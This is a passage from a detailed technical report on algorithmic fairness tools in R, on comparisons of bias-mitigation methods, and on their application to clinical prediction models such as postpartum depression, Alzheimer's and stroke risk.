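Wiśniewski and Biecek (2021) designed *fairmodels* to show directly whether a model is fair. The analyst first wraps the model with DALEX, an R package that gives different kinds of model the same interface. The main function, `fairness_check`, then takes the wrapped model, one vector of protected groups and the name of the privileged group. The vector can contain any number of groups.

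The function calculates five rates for each group: the selection rate, TPR, FPR, PPV and accuracy. It divides each by the privileged group's rate, and the model passes a metric if every group's ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25. The fairness check plot shows these ratios as bars, with the acceptable range in green. The range comes from the four-fifths rule, so Fairlearn's objection to using that rule outside US employment law applies here too.

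The default check can also be too lenient about missed patients, because it tests the TPR but not the FNR, although the package offers both. The model that passed on TPR but failed on FNR in Aequitas would show no problem with missed patients under this default check.

To combine groups into one number, Wiśniewski and Biecek use "parity loss". For a metric $M$ and a privileged group $a$, it is

$$\text{parity loss} = \sum_i \left|\ln\frac{M_i}{M_a}\right|.$$

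Ratios of 0.8 and 1.25 both add 0.22 to the parity loss, so the direction of the gap doesn't matter. The losses add up over groups, so four groups with ratios of 0.8 give a loss of 0.89. An analyst therefore can't use parity loss to judge whether a model is less fair by race than by sex.

Wiśniewski and Biecek tried the package on the German Credit data, a standard set of loan records, with men as the privileged group. A logistic regression passed four of the five metrics, failing on the FPR, which was lower for women. A random forest passed all five and had a total loss of 0.17, compared with 0.62 for the regression. They trained and tested the models on the same people, though they advise checking fairness on separate test data. A random forest can nearly memorise its training data, so its advantage might disappear with new applicants.

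The package has its own R versions of five mitigation methods. Three change the training data: the disparate impact remover, reweighting, and resampling, which copies or drops records. The other two adjust predictions. `roc_pivot` is a form of reject option classification in which the user sets the margin around the cut-off, and the function doesn't search for a good margin. `ceteris_paribus_cutoff` holds the other groups' cut-offs fixed and finds the cut-off for one group that gives the lowest parity loss. This second method suits a hospital that wants to avoid levelling down, because it can lower group B's cut-off without taking flags from group A.

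Wiśniewski and Biecek have since added fairness metrics for regression models, such as predictions of length of stay.

### The fairness package

Kozodoi and Varga's package is older and only measures fairness. It takes predicted probabilities or classes and compares each group in a column with a reference group. RDocumentation's *fairness* (2020) lists some less common metrics among the package's functions, such as parity in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarizes all four cells of the confusion matrix.

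The metric labels can mislead. In an example by ethnicity from Kozodoi and Varga's *fairness*, "Equalized odds" is each group's sensitivity divided by the reference group's. This is usually called equal opportunity, since it leaves out the false positive rate. The example also shows the problem with small groups. Native Americans get a ratio of 1.27, based on a sensitivity of 60% in a group of 11 people, which must be either 3 of 5 or 6 of 10 actual positives. The package prints the group size beside the ratio, so readers can at least see how small the group is.

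CRAN temporarily archived the `fairness` package in 2025. R Observatory's *dsld* records that CRAN removed another package that November because it depended on `fairness`. Kozodoi and Varga released a new version of `fairness` on 14 December. A hospital that relies on a small package should keep a copy of the version it used.

### Several attributes at once with mlr3fairness

The most complete R option is mlr3fairness, an extension of the machine learning framework mlr3. If the analyst marks several columns in the data as protected, the package calculates its metrics for every combination of their values. It can also score predictions from models built outside mlr3. Its equalized odds metric averages the absolute gaps in TPR and FPR, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out. The package also includes report templates for documenting the data, the model and the fairness audit.

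*Fairness Audits and Debiasing Using mlr3fairness* (Pfisterer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) shows a full analysis by sex on the Adult income data. It begins with cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

| | TPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.0 points | 84.1% |
| Logistic regression | 7.1 points | 84.1% |
| Logistic regression with reweighing | 0.5 points | 83.5% |
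| The same, tuned for accuracy and fairness | 0.9 points | 83.9% |
| The tuned model on the final test data | 7.1 points | 84.4% |

Reweighing seemed to remove the gap with almost no loss in predictive performance, but the gap returned on the final test data. Pfisterer and colleagues describe this as a slight violation of their fairness limit and attribute it to the noise in fairness metrics, yet the 7.1-point gap is as large as it was before any mitigation. They tried only three settings in the tuning step to save time, so a longer search might have done better. The result is still a good reason to keep a final test set that plays no part in choosing the model.

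The TPR in this example would also surprise most readers, because the "positive" outcome must be a low income. In results that Pfisterer and colleagues print for the decision tree, the tree correctly labels 99% of the women with low incomes and 93% of the men with low incomes, which matches the reported gap of 6.0 points. Among people with high incomes, it correctly labels 43% of the women and 53% of the men, a gap of 10 points. As with AIF360's favourable label, a hospital should set the positive outcome itself.

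For mitigation, the package offers two versions of reweighing, one that uses weights and one that copies records, and an equalized odds method adapted from AIF360's code. In a May 2023 copy of the source code, the functions in *R/helpers.R* give each combination of attributes its own weights. A check in *Assertions for mlr3fairness* (2023) stops the equalized odds method with an error if the analyst marks more than one column. With one column, the method compares one privileged group with everyone else.

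The 2023 code also contains mistakes. In *Reweighing to balance disparate impact metric*, the strength setting has no effect, so users always get full reweighing. The problems in *Equalized Odds Debiasing* are more serious. The code never changes a prediction outside the privileged group, so it can't close a gap that requires such a change. It also rounds the number of changes up, while AIF360 rounds down. In the earlier example, the method should change a random 16.7% of group A's predictions. If the hospital submitted group A's patients one at a time, the code would reverse every prediction because it rounds up. Submitting a group B patient alone would cause an error.

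Pfisterer, Wei and Lang (2025) may have corrected these mistakes in version 0.4.0. A hospital can check by first running the method on a few invented patient records.

The mcboost add-on may be more useful for clinical risk scores. It adjusts a finished model to improve calibration within subgroups. According to RDocumentation, it also supports survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death.

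### Fair regression and causal graphs

Biostatisticians often prefer regression because they can interpret the coefficients. The fairml package (Scutari, 2026) offers three kinds of fair regression, including one that Scutari designed. Scutari's method uses a ridge penalty to shrink the coefficients of the protected attributes until those attributes explain no more than a chosen share of the variation in the predictions. When it is run through mlr3fairness, the default limit is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

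When there are several protected columns, the mlr3fairness version of the ridge method forms groups from every combination of their values by default. Pfisterer and colleagues note in the manual that if the analyst turns this off, the method uses only the first column. A model meant to protect patients by race and sex would then protect them only by race if race were the first column.

The *fairadapt* package (Plecko, 2024) changes both the training data and new patients' data. The analyst draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and the package adjusts only the variables that the protected attribute affects. Suppose the graph has an arrow from race to earlier hospital visits but none from race to age. If a patient in group B has more visits than 75% of similar patients in that group, the package would replace that number with the one at the same rank among similar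 patients in group A. It would leave the patient's age unchanged.

The disparate impact remover can't make that distinction, but fairadapt's result depends on the graph. Clinicians who disagree about whether race affects a variable will get different data and possibly different flags.

### The aif360 package still needs Python

The R version of AIF360 is a set of R commands that run the Python library, so the user has to install both. Ecosyste.ms' *Packages* lists its only CRAN release (de Queiroz, Ronaghan and Swaminathan, 2020) as removed. The package includes adversarial debiasing, the disparate impact remover, the prejudice remover, reject option classification and reweighing.

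The analyst defines each group by one column name and one value, such as `list("race", 1)`, although AIF360's Python metrics can define a group by several attributes. The example in RDocumentation's *classification_metric* entry is also risky to copy because it labels the value 1 as privileged when it creates the data but as unprivileged when it calculates the metrics, which would reverse the sign of every difference. Anyone willing to install Python is better off using AIF360 or Fairlearn directly in Python.

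### What pasting columns together loses

With the fairmodels and fairness packages, an analyst must combine race and sex into one column to check them together, as in Aequitas. This takes one line of R but has several drawbacks.

Both packages compare every subgroup with a single reference group, so the choice of reference matters, as it does in Aequitas. If White men are the reference, with a TPR of 70%, then Black women at 57% and White women at 86% both pass in fairmodels, even though their rates differ by 29 points. Repeating the check with each subgroup as the reference would detect this gap.

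Mitigation can have a similar problem. If White men are the privileged group, `roc_pivot` favours all the other subgroups near the cut-off, including White women, for whom this model already works best. Reweighting is safer because it calculates weights for each pasted group.

Pasting also turns age into bands, and the choice of bands can hide a gap or create very small groups. Marking several columns in mlr3fairness doesn't avoid this. The package calculates a separate result for every distinct value, according to CRAN's *Machine Learning Fairness Extension for mlr3*, so age in years would produce dozens of groups.

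fairmetrics is stricter still because it compares only two groups, so the analyst has to compare Black women with one other subgroup or with everyone else combined. A practical approach is to use mlr3fairness to find the subgroups that differ most, then use fairmetrics to calculate a confidence interval for the gap between them in new patients.

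## Which mitigation methods do best in head-to-head tests?

Setting a separate cut-off for each group has the best record in the strongest comparisons, but it depends on good risk scores and on knowing each new patient's group. Other methods do well in some tests and badly in others. Most of the evidence comes from data on income, credit, crime and public services.

### Early results changed with the split

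In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues tested four fairness methods, including the disparate impact remover and the prejudice remover, alongside ordinary classifiers. Their five datasets covered income, credit, firefighters' promotions and two versions of the COMPAS data. They randomly split each dataset ten times, using two-thirds of the people for training and the rest for testing.

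No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and the same method could look fair on one split and unfair on the next. Small samples probably explain part of this. The promotions dataset has only 118 people, so each test set had about 39. In a group of 20, one more promotion changes the selection rate by 5 percentage points.

When Friedler and colleagues merged all non-White groups into one, support vector machines trained on data from the disparate impact remover became more accurate. The researchers suspected that the remover preserves more information when each group is larger.

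They also found that many fairness metrics rise and fall together. Most fell into two clusters, one for selection rates and one for error rates, so they recommended reporting a metric from each. A study that reports 20 fairness metrics therefore provides much less than 20 times the evidence of a study that reports one.

### A large test of AIF360's methods

Later studies tested more methods on more splits. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested ten methods from AIF360 and two from software engineering research, or 17 counting the different versions of some AIF360 methods. They used eight tasks, each with one protected attribute, and seven kinds of model, and repeated each test on 50 random splits.

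On average, the methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced performance in 53%. Reweighing was the most dependable. In 77% of runs, it either improved both fairness and performance or gave a better trade-off than the crude baseline of replacing predictions with the most common label. Yet it gave the best result in only 13% of comparisons. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then tunes the model for both fairness and performance, came first most often, at 30%, followed by the disparate impact remover at 27%. Dependability matters more to a hospital that has time for only one method than to one that can test several on its own data and choose the best.

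Learned fair representations improved fairness in 71% of cases, more often than any other method, but greatly reduced performance in 89%.

Fairness and performance both got worse in 25% of runs, which is about what a method with no effect would produce by chance if random changes in the two are unrelated. Chance can't explain the result for calibrated equalized odds with its default mix of errors, where both got worse in 68% of runs. The code for that setting appears to contain a mistake.

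Combining mitigation methods doesn't always improve results. *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) reports a test of combined methods from AIF360, which covered 60 combinations on four datasets, according to a summary in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023). Overall, using several methods together improved fairness but lowered performance compared with using one, and adding another method didn't always help. Some combinations also harmed the privileged group, another case of the levelling-down problem.

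### Tests on real public services

Chen and colleagues noted that tests on deployed systems would be valuable, but that the code and data for these systems are rarely public. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) used data from three government partners and a public dataset on school crowdfunding in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*.

| Prediction | Cases | Groups differ by | Number selected |
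|---|---|---|---|
| Return to jail among people with mental health needs, Kansas | 61,192 | Race | 500 |
| Housing safety violations, California | 4,593 | Median income | 500 |
| Pupils leaving school, El Salvador | 801,242 | Age relative to grade | 10,000 |
| School projects that miss their funding goal, United States | 210,310 | Poverty level | 1,000 |

Each service could help only a fixed number of cases, so Lamba and colleagues measured precision among the cases selected and compared true positive rates between groups. They trained models on earlier years and tested them on later periods, which is closer to real use than a random split because conditions change over time.

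The most accurate models had true positive rates (TPRs) that differed between groups by 30% to 100%. Only the approaches with separate cut-offs for each group consistently removed these gaps, with almost no loss of precision. Selecting more people from a group can only raise its TPR, so for a fixed total there is one division of places that makes the rates equal. For example, a programme with 100 places might take the 75 highest-risk Black people and the 25 highest-risk white people. Lamba and colleagues found the division that equalised the rates in one period and applied it to the next.

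They think precision held up because far more people needed help than the services could reach, so there were many equally good ways to choose whom to help. But the number of places is fixed, so some people still lose out.

The other methods were less reliable:

- Removing the protected attribute reduced the gap in two problems, had no effect on housing and made the jail model slightly less fair.
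- Six ways of resampling the training data gave inconsistent results, and none produced a fair model for jail or housing.
- Choosing the fairest of many ordinary models removed the gap in crowdfunding but cost nearly half the precision. In the jail problem, a gap of 27% remained.
- A fairness constraint during training reduced the gap slightly in three problems and widened it in the fourth.

The last result is weak evidence about in-processing in general, because the constraint equalised error rates at the model's usual cut-off, and selecting the top 500 cases moved that cut-off. Lamba and colleagues left out Fairlearn for a similar reason, since it output yes-or-no labels and they needed a ranking. A hospital with a fixed number of nurse visits would have the same problem. The winning method also extended the team's own earlier work.

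### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Most mitigation methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so a single result shows only one point on a curve. Suppose one method gives 82% accuracy with a 6-point fairness gap and another gives 80% with a 2-point gap. To tell which is better, the analyst needs to know how accurate the first would be with a 2-point gap. A fuller comparison runs each method at many settings and plots its Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and fairness.

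Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that earlier studies had treated post-processing unfairly in two ways. Those studies required exact equality from post-processing but only approximate equality from other methods. They also compared methods built on different base models, so an apparent gain in fairness might come from a better base model.

Their solution to the second problem is "unprocessing", which removes the fairness constraint from a finished model. These invented figures show how it works:

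| Model | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary boosted trees | 83% | 30 points |
| B: neural network trained for fairness | 80% | 5 points |
| B after unprocessing | 81% | 28 points |
| A after post-processing | 81% | 5 points |

A is more accurate and B is fairer, so the first two rows don't show which is better. To unprocess B, the analyst keeps its risk scores and chooses the cut-offs for each group that give the highest accuracy, regardless of the gap between groups. Both models are now free of fairness constraints, and A is more accurate, which suggests that its scores are better. The analyst then sets A's cut-offs to allow the same 5-point gap as B, and A is more accurate by one point.

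In symbols, $\pi_r(f)$ is model $f$ with the best cut-offs that keep the gap within $r$. Exact equalized odds is $\pi_0(f)$, and unprocessing is $\pi_\infty(f)$. Unprocessing barely changes an ordinary model, because if the scores are calibrated in every group, the best unconstrained cut-off is the same for all of them:

$$t = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a missed case}}.$$

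If missing a sick patient is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/5, or 20%.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on five US census datasets, each used once with four racial groups and once with two, and on a survey of medical care. They paired four kinds of base model with learned fair representations from AIF360, three methods from Fairlearn (CorrelationRemover, exponentiated gradient and grid search) and FairGBM, and tried 50 random settings for each pairing. In every test, they took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and adjusted its cut-offs to allow gaps of different sizes between groups. At every gap size, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals.

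Of the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best. Exponentiated gradient and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, while calculating the cut-offs usually took a few seconds. Hardt had co-invented the best-performing method, but Cruz had led the work on FairGBM, so between them they had an interest in both methods.

The result holds under several conditions:

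- The hospital must know each new patient's group and be allowed to use it. If it can't use race to set cut-offs, a method such as exponentiated gradient or FairGBM may still be the better choice.
- The scores must be close to the best possible. Cruz and Hardt chose the best of 1,000 models on each dataset, whereas a hospital with a vendor's model has only one. Theorists have also constructed cases in which post-processing does worse than other methods.
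- The tests covered tables of records, equalized odds and plain accuracy, which is a poor goal for a rare illness.
- The datasets were large. On the medical care survey, with about 49,000 records, the confidence intervals were wide.

Fairness methods may still be useful in training. On three of the five census datasets with four racial groups, the most accurate scores came from boosted trees trained with CorrelationRemover or grid search and then unprocessed.

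### OxonFair against Fairlearn and AIF360

OxonFair also sets a cut-off for each group, but it chooses the cut-offs on held-out data. Its developers, Delaney and colleagues, compared it with Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient on the Adult income data, using default model settings and equal opportunity as the goal.

| Model | Test accuracy, both toolkits | Fairlearn gap: training data | Fairlearn gap: test data | OxonFair gap: held-out data | OxonFair gap: test data |
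|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 81% | 0 | 8.8 points | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Random forest | 86% | 0 | 7.5 points | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |

The models had memorised the training data, so Fairlearn's method found no gap to correct. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning can avoid this, and they describe the two toolkits as largely comparable on simple tabular data when the goals are accuracy and a standard fairness metric. An analyst can also get much of the same protection in Fairlearn by giving ThresholdOptimizer a trained model and data from patients held out of training.

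OxonFair did better than AIF360 on balanced accuracy and demographic parity. Most of AIF360's methods aren't designed to optimize balanced accuracy, so this result partly reflects the choice of goal. Including AIF360 also required reducing race to two groups.

OxonFair can estimate a person's group when the record doesn't contain it, which relaxes the main condition on Cruz and Hardt's result. On the COMPAS data, this approach gave trade-offs at least as good as those of the existing toolkits. A hospital may find it harder to justify guessing a patient's race than asking for it, and Delaney and colleagues accept that using their toolkit may be legally or ethically inappropriate in some settings.

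With two groups, OxonFair took less than a second and Fairlearn took 20 seconds, but with five groups each took over 40 seconds. OxonFair's search grows exponentially with the number of groups, so it would be impractical for 40 intersectional subgroups. For equalized odds, Delaney and colleagues concede that Cruz and Hardt's method gives better solutions because it can use random decisions.

### Newer benchmarks

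*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) presents an open-source pipeline that scores each mitigation method on 11 fairness metrics and four performance metrics. It covers 12 methods and six kinds of model. The seven datasets, all from health care, give 11 pairs of dataset and protected attribute. With two ways of comparing fairness before and after mitigation, this makes 69,696 configurations, compared with at most 8,232 in the earlier studies the paper lists.

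Much of that increase comes from scoring the same results in more ways. There are 12 × 6 × 11 = 792 combinations of method, model and data, each scored in 88 ways, and some of the metrics overlap. The design is still useful because it ranks the methods separately by metric, model and data balance, so analysts can look up the case most like their own. Criscuolo and colleagues found that mitigation often reduces performance, but some methods improve fairness with minimal loss.

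Researchers have also recently tried using large language models to classify tabular data, with prompts and examples chosen to reduce bias. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reports that traditional mitigation methods consistently did better, though this finding may soon be outdated as language models improve.

For images, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares 13 methods with an unmitigated model. On a dataset of celebrity faces, OxonFair scored 78.1 for equalized odds, where higher is fairer, while the unmitigated model scored 81.9. OxonFair's developers had reported large improvements on the same dataset. The two teams may have given OxonFair different goals, which would strongly affect its results because it optimises whatever the user specifies.

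### Why the rankings disagree

AIF360's equalized odds method gave the best result in only 4% of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, yet post-processing for equalized odds performed best in Cruz and Hardt's tests. Both methods come from the same 2016 paper, but AIF360's version randomly changes yes-or-no predictions to make error rates exactly equal across groups, while Cruz and Hardt used the full scores and allowed a gap between groups. In one of their examples, allowing a 5-point gap made random decisions unnecessary.

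The studies also differed in other ways that affect the rankings:

| Study | Model settings | Test data | Performance measure | Results compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues | Tuned fairness settings | 10 random splits | Mainly accuracy | Mostly single points |
| Chen and colleagues | Default for the standard models | 50 random splits | 11 measures | Single points against a crude baseline |
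| Lamba and colleagues | Wide search | Later time periods | Precision among those selected | Single points |
| Cruz and Hardt | 50 random settings per pairing | One held-out fifth of each census dataset | Accuracy | Whole curves |

The base model can affect how well mitigation appears to work. Across all the methods Chen and colleagues tested, 39% of runs with logistic regression reduced bias with an acceptable loss of performance, compared with 27% for random forests. Changing a model's ordinary settings can also alter its fairness considerably, so a method given 50 tuning attempts has an advantage over one given a single attempt.

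Each method also tends to look best on the metric it targets. When Chen and colleagues set reject option classification to equalise selection rates, it worsened both accuracy and the selection-rate gap in 1.3% of runs. The same setting worsened both accuracy and the average-odds gap in 22.6% of runs.

The number of groups affects the result. In Cruz and Hardt's income data, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points across four racial groups but 16 points when the data included only Black and white people. On two other datasets, the two-group gap was under 1 point, so any method had almost nothing to correct.

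A hospital can avoid most of these problems by running its own comparison in Aequitas Flow. As Jesus and colleagues describe, the package can plot a confidence interval for each method's combined fairness and performance, which AIF360 and Fairlearn don't do. The analyst should include simple group cut-offs among the methods, give each method the same number of attempts, and hold back the most recent patients' data for the final test.

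## What happened when the methods were tried on patient data?

Reweighing has narrowed racial gaps in several sets of medical records, but other methods have been much less consistent. In a test of about a dozen methods on stroke prediction, only around a quarter of the attempts narrowed the gap between subgroups, and on average the gap grew.

### Choosing people for extra care

AIF360's medical expenditure tutorial simulates a health service that uses a model to choose people for care management. The model uses data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health spending, to predict whether a person will have high use of care, defined as at least 10 medical visits and nights in hospital combined. About 17% of people had high use. The protected attribute is race, with non-Hispanic White people as the privileged group and everyone else as the unprivileged group. In the training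 data, people in the unprivileged group were about half as likely to have high use as those in the privileged group.

The tutorial's developers trained each model on 7,915 people, used another 4,749 to find the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy, and tested it on 3,166 more. They compared reweighing with the prejudice remover, which adds a fairness penalty to logistic regression. In the table, a negative gap means the rate was lower for non-White people.

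| Model | Balanced accuracy | White people flagged | Non-White people flagged | TPR gap (points) | FPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.6% | 45.5% | 19.4% | −22.3 | −18.9 |
| Logistic regression, reweighing | 75.4% | 35.1% | 26.4% | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| Random forest | 76.4% | 42.6% | 20.7% | −11.4 | −16.4 |
| Random forest, reweighing | 75.9% | 37.9% | 21.6% | −6.1 | −10.7 |
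| Prejudice remover | 68.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% | +14.8 | −4.3 |

The tutorial reports the difference $d$ and the ratio $r$ between the two selection rates, but not the rates themselves. The rate for White people is $d/(r-1)$, and adding $d$ gives the other group's rate. The FPR gap can be calculated from the TPR gap and the average odds difference.

With logistic regression, reweighing almost eliminated the TPR gap and lowered balanced accuracy by about 2 points. The test data contained only about 540 people with high use, so the remaining gap has a margin of error of at least 8 points, but the reduction in the gap is far too large to be noise.

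With logistic regression, the selection rate (the share of people flagged) rose by 7 points for non-White people and fell by 10 for White people. With the random forest, it rose by only 1 point for non-White people and fell by 5 for White people, so most of the change was a loss for the better-served group. Some of the lost flags were probably false alarms, but the tutorial doesn't report each group's TPR, so there is no way to tell how many.

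The developers describe the prejudice remover's model as slightly fairer than the reweighed logistic regression, though much less accurate. It is fairer if fairness means similar selection rates, but by equal opportunity it overcorrected. The share of people with high use that it caught was 15 percentage points lower among White people than among non-White people. The average odds difference was only 0.05 because the TPR and FPR gaps partly cancelled each other out. The developers tried only one penalty setting, so a weaker penalty might have given a better result.

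They then tested the reweighed logistic regression on two later groups of survey participants, 33,245 people in all. The TPR gap was +3.0 points in the first group and −0.4 in the second, and balanced accuracy was 73% to 74%. These results are more reassuring than those in the mlr3fairness example, where the gap returned on the final test data.

The ratio of selection rates fell from 0.81 in the first later group to 0.74 in the second. The developers took this as drift and retrained the model on newer data, which raised the ratio to 0.83 with almost no change in balanced accuracy. But the ratio in the original test was 0.75, so the fall may have been ordinary variation between samples. A hospital that retrains its model whenever a fairness metric changes this much could be reacting to noise.

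### Three studies of postpartum depression

Three research teams have tested fairness methods on models that predict depression after childbirth. They reached different conclusions, partly because they defined the illness differently.

| Study | Patients | How the study defined the outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 573,634 people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes | Depression recognised by a clinician, or use of mental health services | Black and White |
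| Liu and colleagues | 17,630 at an academic medical centre and 37,673 in a research network | Diagnosis codes and clinicians' notes | White and non-White |
| Wong and colleagues | 19,430 at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles | A high score on a screening questionnaire | Racial and ethnic minority patients and others |

Park, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, used insurance records of births from 2014 to 2018. After adjusting for other risk factors, they found that the odds of recognised depression were about twice as high for White patients as for Black patients. They trained three kinds of model and compared reweighing, the prejudice remover and deleting the race column.

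The table shows the main example results. The selection ratio is the share of Black patients flagged divided by the share of White patients flagged. The reweighing figures for service use come from a scoping review, *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*.

| | Depression: selection ratio | Depression: TPR gap (points) | Service use: selection ratio | Service use: TPR gap (points) |
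|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.31 | −19 | 0.45 | −11 |
| Race deleted | 0.61 | −5 | 0.63 | −4 |
| Reweighing | 0.79 | +2 | 0.85 | −2 |

Deleting race removed most of the TPR gap for depression, which suggests that the original model relied heavily on the race column itself. Reweighing did even better, especially on selection rates, which it is designed to equalise. These results cover only fairness, so they don't show how the methods affected accuracy. Park and colleagues also found that performance varied with the model, the outcome and the method.

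The scoping review lists two more successes for reweighing. In a model of deaths in intensive care, false negative rates differed by 1.6 points after reweighing, which was not statistically significant. In a model of health care costs, an average of four fairness metrics improved from 0.12 to 0.06. That average is hard to interpret because one of the four is a ratio and the others are differences.

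Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, reached the opposite conclusion about reweighing. They were preparing an existing logistic regression model for use in a health system, where it would prompt clinicians to offer patient education, lifestyle counselling or a social work referral. They compared five changes to the model:

1. Keep the original model but set the race columns to zero for every patient.
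2. Retrain the model without race.
3. Reweigh the training data using the recorded depression rates, with race reduced to White or non-White.
4. Do the same, but assume a depression rate of one in seven, the figure in the research literature.
5. Use the one-in-seven weights and remove race entirely.

The one-in-seven versions are meant to account for the possibility that the records show who received treatment rather than who was depressed. In the 2019 data, 9.8% of patients had recorded depression. Raising that share to one in seven would make each of those patients count as about 1.5 people on average. This could help the model find more patients at risk, but it would push the predicted risks above the recorded rates.

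Ignoring race gave the best overall combination of performance and fairness. It also suited the health system's reviewers, who had questioned the use of race in the model. The software would show clinicians the main reasons for each prediction, and the reviewers doubted that clinicians could interpret race as a reason or act on it sensibly.

Two differences could explain the disagreement with Park and colleagues. Park's original model had a very large gap, whereas Liu and colleagues found only "some unfairness" at the medical centre and fair performance in the research network. Deleting race may be enough when the gap is modest. Liu and colleagues also counted any TPR gap of up to 10 points as fair. By that standard, deleting race would also have made Park's model fair on equal opportunity, though not on selection rates.

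The third study, *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024), predicted high scores on a questionnaire instead of diagnoses. Its models flagged racial and ethnic minority patients more often and missed fewer of those who went on to score highly. The false negative rate for these patients was 18 points lower on average, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2024). The models were not very accurate for anyone, with average AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.64.

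In Park's data, reweighing raises the predicted risk of Black patients relative to White patients, because clinicians recorded depression less often in Black patients. If minority patients have a higher recorded rate, as they might when depression is measured by questionnaire, the same formula lowers their predicted risk and fewer of them are flagged. A hospital that copied the method without checking its own rates could shift care away from the patients it meant to help.

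### When the gap is too small to test a method

In *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) tried five AIF360 methods covering all three stages. Their data came from 757 people, 157 with Alzheimer's disease and 600 with mild cognitive impairment, a less severe condition. The models had to tell the two diagnoses apart, and the protected attribute was sex.

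They reported that mitigation could reduce sex-related bias without loss of performance. They preferred combining logistic regression with the disparate impact remover, which adjusts columns of data so that their distributions are similar in both groups.

| Model | Accuracy | Selection ratio, women to men | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.2% | 0.997 | −0.036 |
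| With the disparate impact remover | 88.1% | 1.02 | −0.003 |

The original model had almost no gap to remove. The 95% confidence interval for its equalized odds difference ran from −0.19 to 0.13, so the data are consistent with no gap or a fairly large one in either direction. The test set was 30% of the sample, which would include about 20 women with Alzheimer's disease. One extra correct diagnosis among them would change the women's TPR by about 5 percentage points, more than the reported improvement.

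The gain in accuracy is also less impressive because an ordinary random forest reached 88.3% without mitigation, only slightly below adversarial debiasing at 88.9%. Neufang and colleagues trained the adversarial model from 100 different random starting points and kept the version with the best combination of performance and fairness. Unless they used separate data to choose it, its score is partly due to luck.

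They also describe the change in the dataset's disparate impact, from 1.167 to 0.823, as a reduction in disparity. A ratio of 0.823 is as large an imbalance as 1.215 in the other direction, so the imbalance reversed and grew slightly. A hospital should compare ratios by their distance from 1, for example by taking logarithms, as fairmodels does.

### FairSelect: many methods, one stroke model

Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested far more combinations in *FairSelect*. Two of the three researchers had earlier built FairLogue, which measures fairness for intersectional subgroups. The new toolkit supports seven kinds of model. It applies mitigation methods separately and together, then compares the results across subgroups defined by race and gender.

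They wrote their own versions of 12 methods, so the results may not match those of AIF360 or Fairlearn. Their published table describes 11:

| Stage | Methods |
|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Reweighting; SMOTE, which adds synthetic records; local massaging, which changes some outcomes near the decision boundary |
| In-processing | Exponentiated gradient; prejudice remover; a separate model for each subgroup; a balanced ensemble; subgroup calibration |
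| Post-processing | Multiaccuracy boosting; a separate cut-off for each group; reject option adjustment |

The balanced ensemble trains several models on random samples balanced across the groups, then combines the models. Multiaccuracy boosting finds subgroups for which a trained model's predictions are consistently too high or too low and corrects them step by step. Each group's cut-off maximises Youden's J (TPR minus FPR) for that group, so error rates can still differ between groups.

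#### Synthetic data

Souligne and colleagues first created artificial patient records based on a glaucoma prediction task. They gave each dataset a flaw that one of the methods was supposed to fix. For example, they changed outcomes near the decision boundary to test local massaging, and made one subgroup very rare to test SMOTE. Such datasets are good for checking that the code works, but they give each method an unusually favourable test.

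Even then, the average improvements were small. Single methods reduced the equalized odds gap by 0.018 and combinations by 0.033. Some combinations did worse than a single method.

#### Real patients

The real data came from 11,160 participants in All of Us, the US research programme that also supplied FairLogue's data. They all had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The models used 385 clinical features to predict whether each person would have a stroke within two years.

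The test was demanding because the training and test patients came from different states and years.

| | Development data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8,777 | 2,383 |
| States | Wisconsin, Minnesota, Arizona, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Texas | Florida, Michigan, Georgia, Illinois, Alabama |
| Start of follow-up | 2018 to 2019 | 2020 to 2021 |
| Black participants | 9% | 28% |
| Had a stroke within two years | 7% | 15% |

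Before mitigation, the models differed enormously in fairness:

| Model | AUROC | Selection-rate gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.826 | 0.087 | 0.360 |
| XGBoost | 0.824 | 0.099 | 0.500 |
| Random forest | 0.824 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Support vector machine | 0.798 | 0.037 | 0.174 |
| Logistic regression | 0.773 | 0.154 | 0.329 |
| Neural network | 0.666 | 0.102 | 0.269 |
| Decision tree | 0.653 | 0.308 | 1.000 |

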